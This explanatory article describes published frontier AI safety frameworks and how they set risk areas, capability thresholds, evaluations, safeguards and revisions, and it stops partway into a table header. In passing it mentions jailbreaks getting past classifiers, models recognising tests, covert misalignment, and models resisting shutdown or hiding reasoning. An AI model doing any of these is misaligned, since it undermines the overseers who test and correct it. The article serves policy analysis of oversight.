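# Company-wide safety frameworks for AI models: what they standardise, where they differ between developers, and whether they can be measured

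## What a company-wide safety framework is

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer writes and publishes for itself, on how it will look for severe risks in its frontier models and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A framework is company-wide when it binds every team in the company and every covered model. Such a framework applies during training, during internal deployment (use inside the company, often before public release) and after release.

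Companies give their safety frameworks different names, but the contents overlap a good deal. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and sorts their contents under nine headings. The contents fall into seven parts, listed here in the order they apply to a model: the risks covered, the capability thresholds, the tests, the required safeguards, the decision to proceed, the reporting, and the revision of the framework itself.

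### One model through the seven parts

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Heron, which it expects to be its strongest so far.

A company decides which risks its framework covers before it starts training a model. It deliberately keeps the list short because other policies cover most of the harm a chatbot can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out four criteria in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. A risk qualifies if the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines offer, the harm could be very large, there is a believable path to it, and it could come too fast or too irreversibly for anyone to react. "Very large" means severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, though the Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard figure. Companies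 look for these paths through threat modelling, in which they work out who might use a model to do harm, what those people would need, and which of those needs the model could supply.

The three most common areas in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some developers' lists are wider. Cohere's includes malware and child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale. Heron's developer chooses the three common areas, and the rest of the example covers biological weapons.

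The next component is the capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. Heron's developer sets it at the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none). Microsoft argues that thresholds described in words are more flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Both kinds of threshold give the framework what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure, in which a specified protection must be in place if a model has a specified ability. The Forum argues that this lets a company prepare for an ability no model yet has, without paying for safeguards years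 too early or rushing to add them too late.

Partway through training, the company starts to run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Biologists write questions and compare Heron's answers with those of experts. In an uplift trial, novices attempt parts of the work with the model's help, and the testers compare their progress with that of novices working without it. These tests are of little use unless the testers draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a dangerous model can look harmless when prompted carelessly. METR found a commitment to elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks, the lowest count under any of its nine headings.

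Heron's results are mixed. It helps novices with some steps and misleads them on others, and nobody at the company can say with confidence whether it has crossed the threshold. Real companies have faced the same uncertainty. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. In August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. To be cautious, Heron's developer proceeds as if Heron had crossed the threshold.

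That triggers the required safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, and one basic kind protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run Heron on their own machines without the company's filters, so the security team limits the number of people and programs that can access them. Other safeguards govern ordinary use. The company trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers for forbidden material), makes an exemption for vetted laboratories, and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes much the same combination for a threshold like Heron's. The company also continually monitors how the model behaves and how people use it.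 Some of these safeguards have to start early, because staff are already using Heron to write code. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it.

Heron now has a dangerous ability and a set of safeguards, and somebody has to judge whether the combination is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold, which applies to the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Frameworks often word this threshold vaguely. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At Heron's developer, outside testers get past the classifiers in two days, so the executives delay the release. Engineers repair the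 classifiers, the testers try again and fail, and a month later the executives approve the release. Not every framework provides for such a halt. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

A framework can also include a competitor condition, a clause that makes a company's own restraint depend on what other developers do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations it says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

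On release day the company publishes Heron's system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. This is a measurable commitment, meaning it is specific enough that an outsider with the right evidence could tell whether the company kept it. The same policy also contains a promise to make "a significant effort", which is much harder to check. Reports may also undergo external assessment, in which people the company does not employ examine them. Anthropic requires this, for instance, when a heavily redacted report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research.

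Half a year later, Heron's developer decides that its biological threshold also covers harmless tutoring and rewrites it, so a different rule will apply to its next model. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow for revision, and companies revise them often, so a statement about a framework holds only for a given version and date. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It reworded the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July of that year, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

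### Documents that resemble a framework

Heron's developer will have published several other documents by now, and a reader could take any of them for the framework.

A safety framework covers the company's conduct, while a specification of model behaviour sets out how the model should act, such as when to refuse, whose instructions come first, and how to handle a request that may or may not be innocent. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. Heron could follow its specification exactly and still exceed the biological threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. The two kinds of document overlap in places. For example, Anthropic plans to search the logs of its own development work for training data that departs from the constitution.

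A usage policy forbids customers from using the model for fraud, harassment, weapons and so on, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Some safeguards in a framework in practice enforce the usage policy where a breach would do the most damage.

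A system card describes one model as it stood at release, so a company publishes many cards under a single framework. The cards are a natural place for outsiders to look for signs that the company followed its own rules.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence under each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example. Its chapter on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The claim that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed has four supporting claims, among them Anthropic's experience with earlier models. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more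 often than the company believes. This structure lets a critic challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. A framework is the standing rule that calls for such an argument. Early versions of Anthropic's framework listed the controls that each level of ability would need, while the current one mostly describes what a developer should be able to argue.

General principles of responsible AI are the broadest of these documents. They state values but seldom set if-then rules that require the company to act when a model reaches a given level of ability. Google has both its AI Principles and Google DeepMind's more specific *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The distinction affects which companies count as having a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, leaves out IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without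 writing rules for severe risks.

### Origin and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Some of its ideas came from other fields. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate the risks an organisation can handle routinely from those that need exceptional precautions. Anthropic's framework was new in applying this distinction to abilities that no model yet had. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt a framework when it released version 1.0 on 17 May 2024.

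Until the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, each company had acted on its own. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM and Samsung, whose published framework concerned AI that runs on devices.

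### Who has published a framework

Several of the twelve have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on a page last updated on 2 December. Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the two earlier risk areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

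OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework standing and added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation and the newer one as an application of parts of it. (Microsoft's framework has the same name as OpenAI's second document, which invites confusion.)

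| Company | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 8 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | in place December 2025 |
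| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | in place December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Risk Management Framework | in place December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | in place December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | in place December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | in place December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | in place December 2025 |
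| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | in place December 2025 |

The rows from Microsoft down are based on METR's comparison, and some of those frameworks may have newer versions. SpaceXAI's is the most likely to have one, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists xAI among the companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

No Chinese developer appears in the table. Three Chinese developers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2025 METR listed all three among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. Other prominent Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, were not among the twenty signatories.

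## Why a large company adopts one standard, and what it covers

A large developer usually has several teams and products. Meta, for instance, has a research laboratory called FAIR as well as the teams behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and all of them work with AI. Such a company could let each unit write its own safety rules. The argument for a single set of rules has four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

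### The argument and its objections

Suppose the imaginary developer of Heron has three divisions: a laboratory that trains Heron, a cloud business that rents it to other firms, and a consumer team that builds it into a phone assistant.

Left to themselves, the divisions would probably set different thresholds. The laboratory might treat Heron as dangerous as soon as it could guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen. The cloud business might wait for a trial with real novices, and the consumer team might not test for biology at all, since hardly anyone asks a phone assistant about viruses. But all three run the same weights, so someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever product has the weakest filter, and a thief will copy the weights from whichever server is least secure. The company's protection is therefore close to that of its least careful division.

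The obvious reply is that one rule fits different products badly. Anthropic has some experience of rigid rules. Its first policy required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round three days late. It explained that the extra days had let its staff draw out the model's abilities better, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. (This was also a convenient conclusion for a company that had just missed a deadline.)

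Companies now deal with the problem by varying what the single rule requires according to how a model will be used or released. For internal use, Meta tests the hacking ability of the base model alone. For its own apps and for paid access by outside developers, it adds tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on material they choose, Meta also fine-tunes it before testing. Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider the scale of a release, because a small private one may carry much less risk. However, each variation gives product teams a reason to argue that their product qualifies for the more lenient requirements.

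The same temptation lies behind the second premise. If every division has its own reviewer, a manager with a late product soon learns which reviewer tends to approve products. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because a reviewer inside a division also knows its sales targets. One standard with one approving office removes that choice of reviewer. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level to each frontier model. The company also withholds some of its tests from the teams that train the models, so that those teams can't train a model specifically to pass them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, which should stop a sales team from promising a partner terms that the policy forbids.

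A company-wide standard needs the consent of the divisions that must follow it, however, so it may be only as strict as the least willing division will accept. Some published wording is consistent with such a compromise. Meta promises to protect the weights of models at its highest risk level only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind judges that, for models that cross its hacking threshold, security above its recommended level is probably not worth the "costs to innovation". Neither phrase proves that a commercial division won a concession, because companies publish their finished frameworks but not the internal arguments over drafts.

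Even if one did, the single standard could still be the better choice, because the least protected copy of the model matters most. A moderate rule in all three of Heron's divisions probably does more good than a strict rule in the laboratory and none in the phone assistant. A framework can also set a minimum, and Google DeepMind's allows stricter measures than it specifies.

The third premise concerns blame. If Heron helps somebody do harm through the phone assistant, the consumer team can point out that the laboratory approved the model, and the laboratory can reply that the consumer team removed a filter. A company-wide standard can settle in advance who is responsible. Anthropic makes one officer responsible for carrying out its policy, interpreting it, and dealing with reports that staff have broken it. But a company can also adopt a common standard without naming anybody, so this premise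 supports only a standard that names someone responsible. Google DeepMind leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it, and the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin.

Finally, a single public standard gives regulators, customers and journalists something to compare with a system card. Few of them could follow a dozen internal policies, even if a company published them all. Anthropic, for example, could admit to being three days late only because it had written down a deadline.

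The drawback is that one edit can loosen a rule for every model and product at once. The clearest example is Meta's revision of April 2026. Under the 2025 version, the response to a "critical" model was "Stop" and the response to a "high" one was "Do not release". The revision changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", so work may now proceed at every level if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also made the levels easier to reach, so more models will trigger the rules. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it mainly has to "substantially contribute" to one. Meta describes the new version as more rigorous, which fits the lower threshold but not the removal of the automatic halt.

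Smaller edits can also change what a framework requires. In May 2025 Anthropic amended one footnote, which removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to protect against.

Outsiders know about both changes because Meta appends a change log to its framework and Anthropic posts marked-up copies of most new versions. If Heron's three divisions each kept their own rules, one could loosen its rules without anyone outside noticing. The four premises hold up reasonably well, mainly because of the first, since gaps between divisions' rules are dangerous as long as several divisions run the same weights. The premises hold up less well for a company whose divisions build unrelated models.

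### The reasons companies give

Companies give shorter reasons when they announce such changes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to the argument about inconsistent thresholds. It describes how Microsoft "re-engineered" its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that covers far more than severe risks. The aim was to let the requirements adapt more easily to new abilities and uses while still applying consistently across the models, platforms and applications the company develops and deploys.

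Microsoft's online *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists the changes to the Standard. The Standard now has one chapter for people who develop AI and another for people who deploy it. Core requirements apply generally, with extra ones for riskier scenarios. Microsoft also folded several standalone policies into the Standard. This repeats the branching approach on a larger scale, with more of the rules in one document but more variation by role and risk.

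Meta announced in April 2026 that its updated standards apply to all its frontier deployments, whether it publishes the weights, sells controlled access or keeps the model closed. It says reliability, security and user protection matter more as AI becomes more capable and more personal. Meta made a similar change to its training. It used to teach models to handle sensitive situations one at a time, which worked but was hard to extend. It now trains them on general principles and the reasons behind them, and expects the resulting protections to be more consistent.

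Anthropic's reason has more to do with getting safety work done. It keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise struggle for priority and resources. Such work needs collaboration, and in some cases sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and it can conflict with commercial aims, so a division acting alone would have good reason to put it off. The pressure to meet the goals comes from having to report failure in public, since they are not hard commitments.

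Anthropic and Google DeepMind also apply the weakest-link argument to the whole industry. Google DeepMind says that some of its protections would have much less social value if other developers did not adopt them. Anthropic fears that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The reasoning is the same as for Heron's three divisions. It also limits what any single company can achieve, since its own standard does nothing about a careless rival with an equally capable model.

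### Models, stages and teams

The term "company-wide" leaves open which models a framework covers, at which stages of a model's life its rules apply, and which teams must follow them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta settle these points differently in their current frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All public models, plus internal ones above a risk bar | Models near or above the general ability of other Google models | New or substantially modified models above an ability test or a computing threshold |
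| Development | Logs and analysis of critical development work planned | Checks on various versions during development | Forecast of abilities, then tests during training |
| Internal use | Published analysis if risks significantly exceed earlier ones | Review of "high-risk" internal uses | Regular assessment, with summaries to authorities as appropriate |
| Public release | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for a big jump in ability | Full assessment before the first external release | Preparedness report with each open or closed release |
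| Teams | One officer responsible for the whole policy | Duties "across all levels of the organization" | Risk review for new launches across the company |

How a framework defines a covered model affects which models get a full assessment. Google DeepMind counts a model as frontier if its general abilities approach or exceed those of "other Google models". This threshold rises as Google builds stronger models, so a new small model with the abilities of last year's best may no longer count, even if last year's best was dangerous. Google DeepMind partly closes this gap by allowing itself to run a lighter check on models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

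Meta closes the same gap in its definition. The definition covers any new model that is likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. It also covers any new model that Meta trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a figure that some laws also use. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company cannot stay under the limit by moving work to a later stage.

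Anthropic has the broadest rule for public models, since its Risk Reports cover every model the public can use, however small or old. The reports cover an internal model only if it is unusually risky.

The companies also assess their models at different times. Meta starts before training by predicting a model's abilities from comparable models, both its own and other companies', and then watches for departures from the forecast. Google DeepMind runs checks throughout development, but its only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first release outside the company. It may skip that assessment when releasing to a small group of trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk. At a similar stage, before trying a model on a small percentage of users, Meta makes a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones. Anthropic schedules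 its Risk Reports by date rather than by release, which suits a company that updates its models constantly.

The texts are least specific about teams. Google DeepMind's framework applies to all of Google and defines internal deployment as release to Google employees, but it does not list units. Meta describes "lines of defense", in which one group manages a risk and another checks its work. It requires a risk review for launches across the company, and a separate internal function periodically examines the product teams' practices. Anthropic lets any employee report a suspected breach, anonymously if they prefer, and offers at least one recipient who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy.

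### Five hard cases

The most pressing case now is a model that only the company's own staff can use. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Such a pause does not by itself stop staff from using new models, so the rules for internal use matter more.

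Anthropic's policy requires a public analysis of any internal model that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those the company has already analysed in public. Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis, counted from when it decides that a model meets this test, not from the day staff start using it. Any model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies for the next Risk Report. The test for public models includes biological weapons, but the test for internal models does not. An internal model could therefore be far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens without requiring a prompt report, provided its other risks had not grown much. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does include sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal deployment.

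Google DeepMind does not require safeguards against misuse for internal deployment, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by staff. Its rules on misalignment and automated research do apply internally, but only to "high-risk" uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Staff could use the same model to summarise meetings without the review required for those uses. This exemption seems sensible, as long as staff do not then use the model for security work without that review.

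Meta acknowledges that loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other use. Yet it promises to send its reports on internal use to "relevant authorities", and the public may learn the details only if Meta later releases the model. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, broad internal use.

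Fine-tuned versions raise a different difficulty because there can be hundreds of them. Suppose the cloud business trains Heron further on chemistry papers for customers who design drugs. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the result would count as the same model because its basic abilities come from the same original training run. It would need a new full assessment only if it had meaningfully new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Meta would presume that a minor modification has its parent model's risk level and needs at least equivalent safeguards. It would produce a new report if the version used substantially more computing power, crossed a risk threshold, or gained tools that materially increased its dangerous abilities.

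Meta's presumption is safe when the parent has a high rating and strong safeguards. It is less safe when the parent has a moderate rating, because a little training on relevant papers might make the version dangerous enough for a higher rating, and someone first has to notice that the modification was not minor. To address this, if customers will be able to fine-tune a model, Meta first trains it on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the worst result. Anthropic's rule for public versions is simpler because its Risk Reports cover all of them, though it may analyse similar models as a group.

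The cloud business may also host models from other developers, which the frameworks largely do not cover. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "our models", and Meta's definition covers models that it is developing. Neither framework has a clause on a rival's model that runs on the company's own servers, so the host depends on the other developer's framework, if there is one. This gap is significant because the host has the billing records and usage logs that could reveal misuse, while the developer knows what the model can do.

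Microsoft and OpenAI set a precedent for joint review with their Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a 2023 account of its safety practices. Microsoft served OpenAI's models to its own customers, and the two companies agreed on capability thresholds. The board reviewed any model that reached a threshold before its first release or before deployment in a partner's products. The companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, two years before anyone published a safety framework. The arrangement depended on an unusually close partnership, so a cloud company with dozens of suppliers would find it hard to repeat.

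A company that openly releases a model's weights cannot take them back. It can no longer monitor how the copies are used, users can remove the safeguards, and later changes to the framework cannot affect copies already released. Google DeepMind allows a model past a threshold to go without the recommended weight security if the company judges "that the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", but its framework does not explain how to weigh the two. The company must still meet a separate requirement to reduce misuse risk to an acceptable level, though it counts the presence of similar, poorly protected models elsewhere as a reason to consider the added risk low.

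Meta has the more detailed procedure, perhaps because it has published model weights for years. It tests open models on the assumption that opponents will retrain them, and it requires an updated report when a closed model becomes open. Here a single standard with separate branches for open and closed models works better than a uniform test, because a filter that protects a closed product is useless once users run the model on their own machines.

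The last case is a newly acquired laboratory. None of the three texts has a rule for it, and their definitions lead to different results. Suppose Heron's developer buys a small laboratory with a powerful model already on sale. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the model would become one of the company's public models and would be covered in the next Risk Report, at most six months later. Google DeepMind's rule requires the full assessment before a new model's first external release. This model has already been released, so it might not get a full assessment until its next substantial upgrade. Meta's definition refers to new or substantially modified models that "we are developing", and its computing threshold to models that "we trained". Read literally, neither phrase covers a finished model that Meta has bought. A company would probably apply its rules anyway, but an outsider could not point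 to a sentence that requires it to. A deadline for assessing acquired models, of say 90 days, would be easy to add.

### Google: a framework that outgrew its laboratory

Google's framework began in its AI laboratory and is now a company-wide policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still hosts it, but the current text relies on Google's AI Principles, security infrastructure and wider safety practices. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) presents the framework as one of several company policies, alongside the content rules for Google's products and the Secure AI Framework, Google's general approach to securing AI systems.

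The organisation around the framework changed in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes to Google DeepMind on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His former deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. A Chinese-language account by 赵, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, describes the laboratory as drawn further into Google's commercial business, with its research more closely tied to the Gemini models.

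Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Among other work, the team assesses the chemical, biological and nuclear risks of Gemini, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), so the move directly concerns matters the framework covers. DIGITIMES described worries inside Google that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear about access.

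There is a reasonable case for moving the team out of the laboratory, because it then does not answer to the people whose release it might delay and is better placed to apply one standard to all of Google. But the team's new department argues for the company before governments, which gives the department reason to prefer findings that are easy to defend in public. Risk assessors also need early versions of a model, the records of its training and help from its engineers, all of which are easier to get inside the laboratory. Whether the move helps or harms will depend mostly on whether the team keeps that access and can still delay a release.

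Google's framework does not help an outsider judge the move because it names no team. Google could move all 90 people without changing a word of it. The framework therefore doesn't need revising whenever teams change, but a major change in who examines the models can also happen with no new version or change log entry. If a company-wide standard had named the responsible unit, Google would have had to announce and explain the move.

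### Microsoft: one company framework and a separate code

Microsoft has several layers of rules. Its Responsible AI Standard covers AI work in general, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers severe risks. In September 2026 the company added a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI models. Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on the draft in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The code would forbid the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

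A separate code specifies how a model should behave, as Anthropic's constitution does, and is not a second framework. A company can reasonably have several codes and still keep one framework as its single standard.

Microsoft also offers its customers models from other developers, which its code for in-house models does not cover. Two models inside the same Microsoft product could therefore follow different rules about shutdown, one written by Microsoft and the other by its supplier, and the customer might not know which model had answered. The Microsoft Standard now separates the duties of developers from those of deployers, which offers a way to handle this. Microsoft can train its own models to follow the code as a developer, and as a deployer it could require suppliers to meet the same few essential rules or refuse to use a model that does not.

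## The levels of danger that trigger action

A company-wide standard is of little use unless everyone in the company can tell when its stricter rules apply. Companies mark that point with thresholds, but they use the word to mean three different things: an ability a model has, a level of risk the company will tolerate, and a test score. A model can exceed one kind of threshold without exceeding the others.

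### Ability, risk and test score

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted", a definition broad enough to cover all three.

A capability threshold concerns only what a model could do without safeguards. A complete description includes who the model would help, what they could do with that help, what they could have done without the model, and how bad the result would be. Google DeepMind uses threat modelling to set each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

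A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. A company might, for example, accept no more than one chance in 10,000 per year that its model contributes to a biological attack. Some invented figures for Heron show how this differs from a limit on ability. Suppose Heron has 100 million users and ten of them want to make a biological weapon. If Heron raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point a year, the expected number of extra attacks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one per decade. Filters that stop 99 attempts in 100 reduce this to one attack per thousand years, which is still ten times the limit. If the company instead gives Heron only to 200 vetted laboratories, the risk may fall below the limit even without filters. Heron's ability is the same in all three cases, so whether it crosses a capability threshold does not change.

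Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all leave the probability of harm out of their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does quantify severe harm, defining it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm without putting a figure on either. Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but they depend mostly on how much a model adds to a dangerous scenario. A model that "substantially contributes" is a material factor in the outcome, and one that "uniquely enables" it is an essential controlling factor. Companies may avoid probabilities because nobody has good figures for the inputs needed to estimate them, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

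The distinction is not always clear. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons refers to "additional expected harm", which depends on how many people try to cause it as well as on what the model can do.

A test score is only evidence of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Meta's hacking tests begin with simple puzzles that ask a model to break into a single, lightly defended target. If the model scores below 75% "pass@10" in every category of puzzle, Meta concludes that its hacking risk is "moderate or lower". Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. For a model that solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, it equals 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>, so a model with only a 13% chance per attempt reaches 75%. Because the test is deliberately this sensitive, a low score is fairly good evidence that a model is harmless, but a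 high score shows only that it needs harder tests.

Developers can also use test scores to express how much risk they tolerate. As an illustration, Meta gives a minimum of 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and a maximum of 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour, for models that have reached certain abilities. Such thresholds make it clear whether a model has passed, but they can remain in place after the tests behind them are outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

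### The margin before a threshold

Companies test models at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. A safety margin is the gap between the threshold and a lower score that serves as an early warning. The margin should be wide enough that a model scoring just below the warning level in one round can't reach the threshold before the next.

Anthropic's first policy measured the margin in effective compute, which multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency gained from better training methods. Tripling both gives nine times the effective compute. The policy called for a sixfold buffer, so the warning had to come at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It also called for new tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level could therefore reach about two-thirds of the dangerous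 level before Anthropic tested it again, leaving a third as room for error.

This arithmetic works only if the company can predict how test scores will rise as a model grows. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not do this confidently. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need proper predictions in future. The revised policy asked only for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance.

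Google DeepMind still leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alerts. It may also move an alert after a model has triggered it, if the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. That is sensible when a test was too easy, but the framework gives no figures for the alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether the company moved one for that reason or for its own convenience.

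When a model's risk is uncertain, Meta assumes the worse result. It provisionally rates a model "high" risk if it reaches 75% on the simple hacking puzzles, and will not deploy it in that setting until the harder tests are complete. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and in AI research it uses High as an early warning of Critical. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at Critical.

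Some thresholds leave little room for a safety margin because they describe something that has already happened. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial effect on progress. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by using both an early and a late sign of Critical ability. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, and the late one is several months of much faster progress. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling of progress that it either observes or expects.

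### The thresholds of four companies

The table paraphrases the capability thresholds in the four frameworks. The wording matters a good deal, as the example further on shows.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Meta, version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
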